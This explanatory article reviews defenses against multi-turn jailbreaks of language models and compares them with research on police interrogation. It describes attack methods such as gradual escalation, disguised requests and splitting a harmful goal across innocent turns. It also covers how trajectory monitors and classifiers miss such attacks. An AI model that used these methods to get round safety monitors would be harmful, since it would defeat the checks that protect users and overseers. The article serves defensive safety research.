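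A 2025 project called *MUSE*, separate from the later testing platform of the same name, reduced attack success by up to 24% compared with standard training on preferred and rejected replies. It used a small Llama model to generate practice attacks, and training on them also helped a much larger Llama model and a Qwen model. Developers may therefore not need to collect new attacks for every model.

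A model can also learn the wrong rule from its training data. If all the attacks are long conversations and the harmless examples are short, the model can do well in training by refusing whenever a conversation gets long. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to prevent this by matching harmless conversations to attacks in length and style. It also tests models on harmless requests and on kinds of attack absent from the training data.

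### Silence and other fixed rules

Silence is the only one of these human defenses that requires no judgment about what the questioner is doing, so someone who says nothing does not need to recognize flattery, false evidence or gradual escalation.

Alison's team examined how convicted terrorists had resisted police questioning. Some stayed silent or refused to look at the interviewer. Others answered every question with "no comment", gave one-word replies, claimed not to remember or repeated a prepared statement. Some talked at length about something else or took back what they had said earlier.

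Most people do not follow such a rule. In the United States, police must tell suspects in custody that they have the right to remain silent and to have a lawyer, but Kassin and colleagues estimate that at least four in five give up these rights. Many don't understand their rights. In one study, about a third of respondents wrongly believed that giving up the right to silence was permanent, and 46% thought police could not use a statement made "off the record". The law also makes the rule harder to follow, because since 2010 suspects have had to speak up to claim the right to silence.

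Police also influence whether suspects give up their right to silence. They may present the warning as a formality, or begin questioning without asking whether the suspect agrees to talk. In experiments, both approaches made mock suspects more likely to give up the right, and a rule offers little protection if the interrogator can first persuade the suspect to abandon it.

People who decide to admit nothing also often fail to keep to that decision. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group cites research on convicted offenders in which 32% of those who had planned not to confess confessed anyway. About half of all the offenders had been undecided at the start. The group also suggests ways for interrogators to respond to a silent subject, such as calmly describing resistance as normal and waiting for it to fade.

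Silence protects people who can keep it up, but the evidence suggests that few do. It also has to be complete. Scharff's prisoners refused to answer military questions, then gave him the same information while chatting.

### A refusal that context cannot change

Developers can try to train a model to refuse a harmful request however the user presents it. Suspects can misunderstand a warning about their rights or give those rights up, but this defense relies on neither warnings nor rights. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, meaning that a change in presentation changes the model's response even though the request is just as harmful. The researchers paired 100 plainly harmful requests with disguised versions and trained the model to answer each disguised version as it would answer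 the plain one.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used similar pairs but kept only those in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily each model refused before training. The method resembles the most effective lesson in Sagarin's experiment, since the model learns only from disguises that have already worked on it. The researchers also tested the trained models on harmless requests that look harmful, because a model could become consistent by refusing everything.

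This training assumes the model handles the plain request correctly. If the model answers a harmful request even without a disguise, it has no refusal to copy to the disguised version. Most of the disguises in these studies fit inside one message, so the training may not cover gradual persuasion over ten turns.

The larger difficulty is deciding when a model should ignore context. A fixed refusal suits a short list of catastrophic requests, which few honest users make. But if developers also trained the model to ignore context in questions about computer security, it would refuse many people who have good reasons to ask.

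### Protections that someone else enforces

Suspects who are tired, young or frightened may be unable to protect themselves, no matter what they know. Kassin and colleagues therefore propose measures that don't depend on the suspect's skill or judgment. Police would record every interview in full, limit how long questioning lasts and stop presenting false evidence. Young and vulnerable suspects would have a lawyer present.

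Full recording of interrogations has the best direct evidence. In one experiment, 61 police investigators questioned mock suspects, and half of the investigators knew that a camera was running. Those who knew were less likely to use minimization, and suspects felt that these investigators tried less hard to get a confession. In another experiment, police told some of 122 real suspects that a camera would record them. None of the informed suspects refused to continue, and they talked as much as the others and were as likely to confess. Recording therefore seems to restrain interrogators without silencing suspects, although neither experiment shows that it reduces false confessions.

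A recording also shows how a confession developed. James Trainum, an American detective, obtained a confession that turned out to be false. When he watched the recording years later, he realized he had unintentionally shown the suspect evidence and mentioned details that she then included in her confession. He had not noticed this during the interview because he was convinced she was guilty.

The protection in Trainum's case depended on seeing a pattern over time. A reviewer could find the problem only by comparing what the detective said early on with what the suspect said later. For the same reason, Kassin and colleagues want recording to begin with the first interview, whereas many American laws require it only once the suspect is in custody. But people can misinterpret even a complete record. Judges and juries have sometimes believed false confessions even when they could watch the interrogation,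 and people see less coercion when the camera shows only the suspect.

The other proposals rest on less direct evidence. Experiments show that presenting people with false evidence produces false confessions, which is a strong argument for the bans on this tactic in England, Germany and Japan, among other countries. Since 2021, ten American states have also banned police from lying to minors during interrogations. But the experiments don't measure how well these bans work. The only evidence for time limits is the link between long interrogations and known false confessions. Under the proposal, a detective would need a supervisor's permission to go over the limit. Supervisors could enforce it by tracking the time, without having to recognize which tactic a detective is using.

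The main argument for lawyers is that suspects understand their rights poorly. Parents do not seem to be an adequate substitute, because even those who care about the suspect often do not know the rules well enough to help.

Companies can apply some of these measures to models by keeping logs, limiting the number of turns and checking users' claims against reliable records. The closest counterpart to a lawyer is a second model that has not taken part in the conversation. *THRD* (2026) separately assesses the conversation history and the model's latest reply, citing evidence that models recognize harmful content better when judging it than when writing it. Similarly, Trainum saw more in the recording than he had in the room. But the second model still reads the attacker's messages and may find them as convincing as the first model did.

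Police laboratories have a similar problem. Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which knowing about a confession led fingerprint examiners to change earlier judgments and polygraph examiners to see more deception in ambiguous charts. They recommend that police not tell forensic examiners about confessions.

### Judging the current request without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo's "pretext stripping" applies much the same idea to models. A system could carry it out in four steps:

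1. The user sends a message, and the software copies it without any of the earlier turns.
2. The software sends this copy to a safety check, which may be the same model in a fresh conversation or a separate one.
3. The check decides whether the message would be acceptable from a stranger who had given no explanation.
4. If it would not, the system refuses. Otherwise, the original model answers with the full conversation in view.

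An attack then has to get past both the check and the original model. If A is the event that the model complies with the history in view, and B is the event that the message passes the check alone, then

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The attack cannot succeed more often than it would against the stricter of the model and the check. If the check behaved like the same model without the conversation history, it would stop nearly all of Kumarappan and Mujoo's illegal-activity attacks on GPT-4o Mini, but it might stop only about a third of those on GPT-5. For offensive content, it might not help GPT-4o at all, because that model complied more often without the history than with it.

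The check should therefore add to the original model's judgment and never replace it. If the system relied only on the isolated message, attacks on GPT-4o involving offensive content could succeed more often than before.

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose this defense without measuring how many harmless requests it would refuse, and it could refuse many. Suppose someone has spent several messages describing a locked trunk inherited from a grandmother, then asks, "How do I open it without the key?" The check excludes the earlier messages, so it cannot distinguish this question from the same words sent by someone who had been describing a neighbor's front door. Depending on how strict it is, it would refuse both or approve both.

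Attackers can exploit this kind of reference. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), a 2024 study found that attacks built on references to earlier turns succeeded between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. An attacking message may contain no harmful words, because its meaning depends on earlier turns that the check discards.

The problem is worse when the harm is spread across several turns. An attacker may ask for a series of ordinary facts and then ask the model to combine them. Each message, including the last, would pass the check on its own. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to use the conversation history, both for divided requests and for instructions hidden in documents that the model retrieves. The blind fingerprint examiner doesn't have this problem, because a fingerprint can be judged without knowing about the confession.

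Removing the conversation history may also remove warning signs that make a model more cautious as a subject develops. While designing their test conversations, Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed that more mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals. The harmless first question in Jordan's experiment had a similar effect.

Wei and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this. They gave unsuccessful X-Teaming attacks five more turns, restarting each from the most promising point it had reached. Across six models, the success rate rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the conversation kept all the history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when it kept only the messages needed to regain the same progress. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increases were 11.3 and 20.1 points. The removed messages had apparently helped the models resist. However, finding the shorter history took additional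 runs, which may have given the attacker extra chances.

Removing the history also does little against the attacks that Wei and colleagues found to work with the last message alone, because that message stays in the input.

A system could instead have the model assess each message alone, record its verdict, and then assess the message again with the full conversation. This follows linear sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic laboratories in which examiners record what they see in the evidence before they learn more about the case. If the verdict changed from refusing to answering, the system would look for the reason. A description of a grandmother's trunk might be a good reason, but ten compliments would not. If the message made no sense alone, the first verdict would be "unclear", and the decision would depend on the history.

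## Detectors that follow the whole conversation

A trajectory monitor scores the conversation so far after each turn, so it keeps the history that pretext stripping discards. Two monitors published in 2026 caught more than nine in ten attacks in their developers' own tests. A monitor with another design missed nearly nine in ten successful attacks in an audit. The monitors can't be ranked from these results because the data differed. But the results suggest that checking every turn is not enough if the monitor judges each turn separately.

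### When to stop

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, define the turn at which a monitor raises the alarm as

t̂ = min { t : p_t ≥ τ }

where p_t is the estimated probability, after turn t, that the conversation is a jailbreak, and τ is the threshold. The alarm comes at the first turn where the estimate reaches the threshold. A low threshold stops attacks earlier, but it also stops more harmless conversations.

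A monitor can raise a false alarm at every turn. If it had an independent 1% chance of doing so each time, it would interrupt 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. The retry formula applies here too, but this time repetition hurts the defender. Scores for neighboring turns are usually similar, so the real rate should rise more slowly. Researchers still need to report false alarms per conversation, because a low rate per turn can add up to a high rate per conversation.

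An alarm can also come too late. If the software displays each reply as soon as the model writes it, a monitor that reacts to a harmful reply can end the conversation only after the user has been shown that reply. The software can avoid this by holding each reply until the monitor has scored it, or by scoring the conversation before the model answers.

### Adding up the evidence from each turn

The simplest way to follow a conversation is to score each turn for harm and add up the scores. The statistician E. S. Page published a rule for this kind of problem in 1954, in a paper on continuous inspection. It is called the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM:

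G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i), with G_0 = 0

G_i is the running total after turn i, and ℓ_i is the evidence of harm from that turn. If s_i is the turn's harm score, then

ℓ_i = log [ P(s_i | attack) / P(s_i | harmless) ]

The evidence is positive when the score is more common in attacks than in harmless conversations, and negative when it is less common. A value of 1.1, for example, means the score is about three times as common in attacks. The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold.

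The table shows two invented conversations and uses a threshold of 2. In one, the requests become steadily more harmful. In the other, the user splits a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent.

| Turn | Rising requests: evidence | Rising requests: total | Divided goal: evidence | Divided goal: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
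| 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 (stop) | −0.2 | 0 |

The escalating requests trigger the alarm at turn four, although no single turn scores near the threshold. When the goal is divided across requests, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

The total cannot fall below zero, so an attacker cannot offset later requests by starting with innocent ones. Without that limit, the innocent first turn would have lowered the total at turn four to 1.9. Twenty innocent turns at −0.2 each would have put the total at −4, and the attacker could then have escalated for much longer before triggering the alarm.

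In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, for a given limit on false alarms, this rule keeps the worst-case delay about as short as any rule can. His proof requires the evidence to be negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. The rule works faster when the average during an attack is higher. If an attack adds 0.5 per turn, the total reaches 2 in four turns, but at 0.1 per turn it takes about 20.

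In the surprise-party example, the rule would stop Maya after two answers, because each adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the sum. But a detector that scores general harm, rather than evidence about one known secret, would rate her question about ice as harmless. The sum would then fail because of the scores being added, and a better stopping rule would not help.

Scoring each turn alone also loses whatever the turns mean together. The full evidence from a conversation x_1, …, x_n is a sum of terms that each take account of the earlier turns:

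ℓ_i = log [ P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), attack) / P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), harmless) ]

With this version, a dull question could count as strong evidence because of the questions before it. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, but a detector that reads the turns together can try to estimate them.

### An audit in which the total did not rise

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested how well the cumulative-sum rule detects divided goals. They ran 1,000 four-turn attacks against each of six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled each attack as a success or a failure, and three people checked some of the labels.

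The monitor was slightly less likely to flag a conversation when the jailbreak had succeeded. It flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.11%) and 523 of the 3,474 conversations without a successful jailbreak (15.1%).

The share of conversations the monitor flagged for each model had little relation to how often attackers jailbroke that model. It flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, which attackers jailbroke 21.0% of the time, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1, which they jailbroke 75.7% of the time. These differences between models do not explain the monitor's low recall. If its alarms had been unrelated to attack success within each model, it would have flagged about 14% of the jailbreaks, which is more than it did.

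Pratap and colleagues conclude that Lorden's condition failed. Because each message was polite and harmless by itself, the evidence stayed in the range of ordinary conversation and the total kept returning to zero. This explanation is plausible and matches the divided goal in the table above. But they infer it from the pattern of alarms, and measuring the average evidence per turn would test it more directly.

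All 6,000 conversations were attacks, and the "clean" ones appear to be those that failed, so the 15.1% is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary users. Flagging a failed attack is arguably correct. If an alarm ended the conversation, some of the 523 might be attacks that the monitor stopped in time, and the figure would make the monitor look worse than it was.

Pratap and colleagues also chose the stopping rule and the scoring themselves. They based the monitor on a framework by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, which has a monitor read the accumulated conversation after every turn but does not specify how to combine the scores. Its developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where, according to the audit, the separate questions looked more suspicious. Another way of combining the scores might have done better than the cumulative sum. Pratap and colleagues call the sum the most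 favorable statistic available, but it is the best choice only under the condition that they say was violated.

The audit also pools two kinds of scorer. A keyword scorer judged half of the conversations, and a language model judged the other half. The keyword scorer would be expected to miss a divided goal under any stopping rule. But even if it caught nothing, the language model could have caught only about 24% of the jailbreaks in its half, assuming jailbreaks were equally common in both halves.

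The audit is therefore good evidence that adding up separate scores for each turn can fail when a goal is split across turns, but much weaker evidence about monitors that consider the turns together.

Another result from the audit supports testing whole conversations. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks, but the four-turn attacks jailbroke those same models between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time. A perfect record on single messages is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds over several. The gap does not measure the effect of the extra turns, however, because the two sets of attacks used different requests.

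### A network trained on whole conversations

A detector could process the entire conversation as one long text. But a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, compares every token (a word or part of one) with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so each layer of the network makes about 37.7 million comparisons.

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, reduce this cost by reading the conversation at two levels:

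1. A small network reads each turn separately. It produces one vector, or list of numbers, that summarizes the turn, and another for each token in it.
2. A second network receives the summaries in order, with labels for their position and speaker, and compares every turn with every other.
3. It also compares the summaries with the individual tokens, in case a summary has lost an important phrase.
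4. It combines the results into a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Reading the turns separately takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer instead of 37.7 million. The detector keeps only the last 24 turns, so it loses the beginning of any longer attack.

The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. Some of the harmless conversations resembled attacks, such as long ones that became steadily more complex. The team then tested the detector on 14,038 other conversations, 5,856 of them attacks. These are the main results, in percent.

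| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-level detector | 92.1 | 2.8 |
| Without the comparison with tokens | 90.8 | 5.1 |
| Without the comparison between turns | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, three checks | 47.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2 | 3.4 |

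The most informative comparison is with the version that averages the summaries. It reads the same turns with the same network but ignores their order and how they relate to one another. Its recall was 16.5 percentage points lower, and it raised more false alarms. Some of that gap may come from dilution, since one harmful turn has little effect on an average of twenty. Shuffling the turns in the test conversations would help separate dilution from the effect of ignoring the turns' order and relationships. If the detector relies on escalation, its recall should fall for attacks that build up gradually but hardly change for attacks with a single harmful message.

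The lead over Claude is less informative because Hu and colleagues trained their detector for this task, while Claude is a general-purpose model. The test also resembled the training data. About four-fifths of the harmless test conversations came from four public collections that also supplied training examples, and the team generated more than half of the test attacks itself. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, but the detector could still do worse on conversations from other sources.

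Hu and colleagues also found that in attacks, the detector gave more weight to later turns, especially the user's, and they suggest that it has learned to recognize escalation. But length may partly explain this pattern. The detector can give weight to turn 21 only if a conversation gets that far, so the pattern would also appear if the attacks in this analysis were longer than the harmless conversations.

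The detector doesn't use the model's latest reply, so a company could run it before the model answers. But the team tested it on complete conversations and did not measure how early it would have flagged an attack. They counted an attack as caught even if the model had already given harmful replies several turns before the end.

### Rules about recorded events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained network with written rules. It records 15 kinds of fact about each turn. Six concern the user's message, such as whether the user states a harmful objective, asks the model to continue or makes the request more specific. Seven concern the reply, such as whether the model gives steps, names a method or refuses. The other two carry forward what the conversation has established, including an objective from an earlier turn.

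SpecGuard raises an alarm when the facts match any of ten rules. Four rules concern a single turn, and six concern two turns in a row. One of the six is

F( H ∧ X( C ∧ Q ) )

H means that the user states a harmful objective, C that the user asks the model to continue, and Q that the reply gives specific, substantive help without refusing. The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "in the next turn", and F means "at some point in the conversation".

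Suppose a user says he wants to get into his neighbor's locked trunk, and the model answers only in general terms. The user then writes "go on", and the model explains how to open the trunk. Pretext stripping would miss this, but the rule connects "go on" to the objective in the previous turn.

Every rule requires a helpful reply, so the user's messages alone cannot trigger an alarm. The software holds each reply until SpecGuard has checked it. SpecGuard finds the facts with 52 fixed text patterns in English and Chinese, which match features such as numbered steps or phrases that introduce a persona. It needs no language model and takes about 14 milliseconds per turn on a desktop processor. Each alarm names the rule, the turns and the passages that matched, so a reviewer can check the reason, whereas Hu and colleagues' detector gives only a probability.

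Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four open safety classifiers on 10,075 conversations. The table gives recall followed by the false-alarm rate, in percent. In SafeDialBench, a conversation counts as an attack if the model gave an unsafe reply. In SafeMTData, every conversation from one attack method counts as an attack, including those that ended in a refusal.

| Detector | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
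|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4 / 2.8 | 96.9 / 10.7 | 90.7 / 3.6 |
| GuardReasoner | 62.7 / 3.0 | 47.5 / 1.8 | 58.3 / 6.5 |
| WildGuard | 29.2 / 1.2 | 48.8 / 0.9 | 53.9 / 2.2 |
| BingoGuard | 22.4 / 1.2 | 15.9 / 1.8 | 5.6 / 7.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.7 / 0.7 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 13.5 / 1.7 |

The paper also averages SpecGuard's results over the two languages of SafeDialBench, which gives a recall of 97.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. The false-alarm rate was much higher in English, where SpecGuard flagged about one in nine harmless conversations, than in Chinese, where it flagged one in 36.

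All four classifiers judged each turn separately, so these comparisons are with single-message filters. The closest alternative is SafeDream, which builds up a learned estimate of safety from turn to turn. Its developers reported 91.8% recall and a 6.6% false-alarm rate on SafeDialBench, and 89.7% and 8.0% on SafeMTData. Li and colleagues copied those figures instead of running SafeDream, so SpecGuard's small lead may not be real. SafeDream's results also suggest that accumulating evidence can work when the estimates are good enough, at least on attacks less evenly divided than those in the audit.

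Most of SpecGuard's lead over the four classifiers comes from the four rules that don't compare consecutive turns. Without the six rules that do, it would have missed 172 more of the 2,005 English attacks and 184 more of the 1,680 in SafeMTData, but it would still have caught about 88% and 80%, far more than any of the classifiers. One of the four remaining rules uses a fact about the earlier conversation, so this comparison somewhat understates the value of the history. The six rules added only 14 and 5 false alarms.

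SpecGuard raises an alarm only when the model gives a helpful reply, but many of the SafeMTData attacks may have ended in a refusal, so its recall on that dataset needs explaining. Either the model had already helped earlier in the conversation, or SpecGuard's text patterns sometimes mistook harmless information for help. The low false-alarm rate makes such mistakes less likely, unless the harmless conversations used to measure it were about milder subjects than the attacks.

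### Reading a model's internal state

A detector can also use the activations a model computes as it reads a conversation. The activations at the latest message reflect the whole history, so measuring them once could in principle capture ten turns of escalation. Only someone with access to the model's internals can measure them, usually the developer or someone running an open model.

Other detectors use gradients, which indicate how the model's parameters would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. Such a detector can calculate the gradients for a compliant reply and compare them with those for requests known to be unsafe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* examines how fragile this method is when an attack spans several turns. It cites a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, who used a conversation's coherence in ways that automated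 single-message attacks do not. A detector that works on those automated attacks may therefore do much worse against a skilled person.

The main worry is that an attack may mislead these detectors along with the model. If an attack changes how the model represents harmful content, as Crescendo seems to, a detector that relies on the same representation could miss the attack just when it succeeds. A separate monitor that reads only the text avoids that particular problem.

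A better signal might be how much the conversation history changes the model's internal representation of the latest message. A detector could measure that representation with and without the history, then check whether the history moved it toward the harmless side. A large shift would mark a conversation that deserves a closer look, but it would not prove an attack, because honest context should also make some requests look more harmless.

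### Predicting when a conversation tips

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a model will switch from desirable to undesirable output. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derived a formula for this tipping point in a highly simplified model, and *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) extended it to real models. The journal Patterns published their study on October 8, 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

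The formula is about attention, the step in which a language model combines the vectors of earlier text into a weighted average. Johnson and Huo compare this average to a compass needle. The model produces whichever kind of output the needle matches best, and each new output then becomes part of the average. Let B be the average vector for desirable phrases, D the average for undesirable ones, and P_i the vector for item i in the conversation so far. The model should then tip after n* desirable outputs:

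n* = Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T) / [ (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T) ]

The dot stands for the dot product, which is larger when two vectors are longer and point in more similar directions. T is a constant set by the model's design. The result is rounded up, and a negative result means the model tips immediately.

The numerator measures how far the conversation so far favors desirable output. The denominator measures how much each further desirable output shifts the conversation toward D. Desirable output can lead to undesirable output when B·D is larger than B·B, because a desirable phrase then matches the undesirable direction better than the desirable one. If B·D is smaller, the model can continue with desirable output indefinitely.

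One of the paper's examples uses two-number vectors, with B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation has two neutral items at (0.4, −0.3) and two added ones at (0.2, 0.2), which lean toward D. With T set to 1, the formula predicts a tip after one desirable output. If the added items are at (−0.2, −0.2) instead, it predicts a tip after four. Earlier content can therefore hasten or delay the tipping point, and Johnson and Huo suggest that developers could insert suitable content to prevent the switch.

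Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, in 18 combinations of model and prompt. The prompts covered subjects such as whether the Earth is flat. After they set aside two borderline cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16. It was right in 16 of the full 18. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13, so the improvement is encouraging but not conclusive.

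Their later tests used larger models. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports good agreement in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In October, the Russian newspaper Российская газета reported that predictions had matched the models' behavior in 18 of 19 cases of switching, across seven models from three companies (*Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы*, 2026). That count includes only cases in which a model switched, so it does not give a false-alarm rate.

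None of this tests whether the formula can detect jailbreaks. The six small models had no safety training, and nobody was trying to manipulate them. Users also have to supply examples of the undesirable output in advance, much as Maya's family had to tell the assistant what to protect.

The simple formula that a monitor would use also treats the conversation as a sum, so it gives the same result for gradual escalation as for the same earlier messages in random order. But shuffling the earlier turns can weaken a real attack, and Johnson and Huo's own examples show that order can change a model's answer. Their fuller theory allows for order effects.

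### Which signals match which techniques

Escalating requests are the best-supported signal a monitor could follow. Foot-in-the-door and Crescendo both produce them, and the cumulative sum can detect them if later turns look worse on their own. SpecGuard has a fact for a request that becomes more specific, and about 31% of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' training data involve escalation. Both detectors worked well overall, but neither paper reports how much this signal contributed. To find out, the researchers would have to remove it and repeat the test.

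Changes of frame are harder to define. About half of the attacks that Hu and colleagues used for training wrap a request in a persona, a research purpose or a story, and SpecGuard records personas and attempts to bypass restrictions. But detecting a frame doesn't show whether it has changed. The man who said he was testing his home network revealed otherwise when he later complained about his bots. None of SpecGuard's 15 facts covers whether a user's later messages fit the purpose they stated.

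A monitor could borrow from the PEACE method, in which interviewers get a full account before raising contradictions. It could record the first purpose a user gives and check later messages against it. Honest people also change their plans or explain themselves badly, so a contradiction would be a better reason to ask a question than to refuse.

Hu and colleagues' training data for their detector included 4,657 attacks in which the user rephrased a request after a refusal until the model complied. They also tested the detector on 390 harmless conversations with polite follow-ups, which can look similar, but they report no separate results for either group. SpecGuard cancels an alarm when the model refuses, and none of its facts records how often the user has tried again.

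Gudjonsson's shift score suggests a more specific signal, which is a change of answer when the questioner has added no new information. A monitor could record when a model moves from refusing to helping and check whether the user gave a reason in between. It would flag a model that refused and then helped after a single "are you sure?", but not one that still refused firmly after five objections. In people, shift measures a lasting difference between individuals, so using it to judge a single conversation is an untested extension.

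The evidence on accumulated content is mixed. The monitor failed when the audit tested this directly, but the framework behind it had done well on its developers' own benchmark, and Yang and colleagues' filter, which read all of the user's messages together, had greatly reduced attack success. Hu and colleagues' high recall does not resolve the question. Divided goals made up only about 4% of the attacks in their training data, and 94 of the 5,856 test attacks came from a collection built around splitting up the harmful intent. The detector could have missed all 94 and lost less than two percentage points of recall.

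SpecGuard has no fact for praise or friendliness, which seems sensible because praise has only a small effect on models and many honest users are polite.

Trainum's recording showed that a suspect had learned details from him, which suggests that detectors could also track who first introduced an important claim. Sometimes the model itself introduces it, as one did when it explained away the company names on a spammer's files. A monitor could record whether each claim that supports a risky answer came from the user, a reliable outside record or the model. If the model had supplied its own justification, the monitor would have reason to request evidence before the next reply.

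## False alarms, split tasks and attackers who adapt

A monitor that is rarely wrong can still raise mostly false alarms, because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90.7% of attacks and flags 3.6% of harmless conversations, as SpecGuard did on one of its test sets. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 3,600 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 41 would be real.

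### How a second check changes the sum

In general,

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The value of π is an assumption here, and it matters a great deal. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, about one alarm in five would be real. If one in 10,000 were, the figure would be about one in 400.

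Better recall would hardly help, because even if a monitor caught every attack with the same false-alarm rate, only one in 37 of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag at most about one in 1,100 harmless conversations.

A second, slower check can get closer to that. It runs only on the 3,700 or so flagged conversations, so the operator can use a larger model. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

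| | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 91 | 3,596 | 1 in 41 |
| Confirmed by the second check | 82 | 180 | 1 in 3 |
| Confirmed, if the two checks make similar mistakes | 82 | 1,798 | 1 in 23 |

The last row assumes that the second check wrongly confirms half of the harmless conversations, which could happen if both checks react to the same words. A second check therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. The second check also misses nine attacks that the first caught and cannot recover the nine that the first missed, so the operator may want to make the first check more sensitive.

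Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a working example called Constitutional Classifiers++. A small model reads each new message with the conversation history and passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier.

### A guarantee about missed attacks

Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold by testing it on known attacks, which gives no assurance about new ones. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides such an assurance through conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples without assuming how the scores are distributed. Conf-Guard scores the conversation after each reply, before the user sees that reply. Low scores are suspicious, and the conversation ends if the score falls to the threshold.

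The developer sets the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect n attacks and mark the first harmful reply in each.
2. For each attack, find the lowest score up to and including that reply. Any threshold at or above this score would have stopped the attack in time.
3. Choose γ, the share of attacks to stop, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)γ rounded up.

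With 99 attacks and a γ of 90%, k is 90. If a new attack resembles the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is at or below the threshold in 90 of those places, so the monitor has at least a 90% chance of stopping the attack in time.

This guarantee bounds the share of attacks that the monitor misses, but it does not limit false alarms. A monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it, and with too few example attacks, that is the only way to do so. With a γ of 95% and 15 attacks, k would be 16, one more than the number of scores. The developer needs at least 19 attacks for that γ. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of attacks the developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses a larger share than the bound.

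The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of data, classifier and setting the researchers tested. To keep false alarms low, they combined the score from an existing safety classifier with a measure of how much each turn differs from known harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded when the researchers set the threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations.

| Source of the conversations | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
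|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT models | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| People | 31.4 | 19.8 |

Conf-Guard did about as well as the best classifier on generated conversations and much better on attacks written by people, but the human-written attacks still succeeded a fifth of the time. To guarantee stopping 90% of them, Conf-Guard would have to interrupt more than 5% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 50 would then be real.

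The guarantee also assumes that new attacks are interchangeable with those used for calibration. Turns within an attack can build on one another, but the attacks themselves must come from the same source. A developer could arrange this in a test by hiring attackers at random from a fixed pool. Real attackers are not in that pool, and they can drop an approach when the monitor keeps stopping their conversations. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. Nobody had designed those other strategies to beat the monitor, so an attacker who studied it could probably do better. The guarantee applies to one conversation at a time, so retries also weaken it.

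### Harmless conversations that resemble attacks

Ordinary conversations can contain escalating requests and fictional framing, which are among the signals that detectors look for. A nurse might ask about the usual dose of a sedative, then the dose for a frail patient, then the signs of an overdose. A student on a computer security course might ask more specific questions as the term goes on, and a novelist might want help writing a forger who sounds competent.

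The measured false-alarm rate depends on which harmless conversations researchers use. In the Conf-Guard tests, GPT-4.1 acting as a safety judge stopped none of the generated harmless conversations. It stopped 12.8% to 14.0% of the harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

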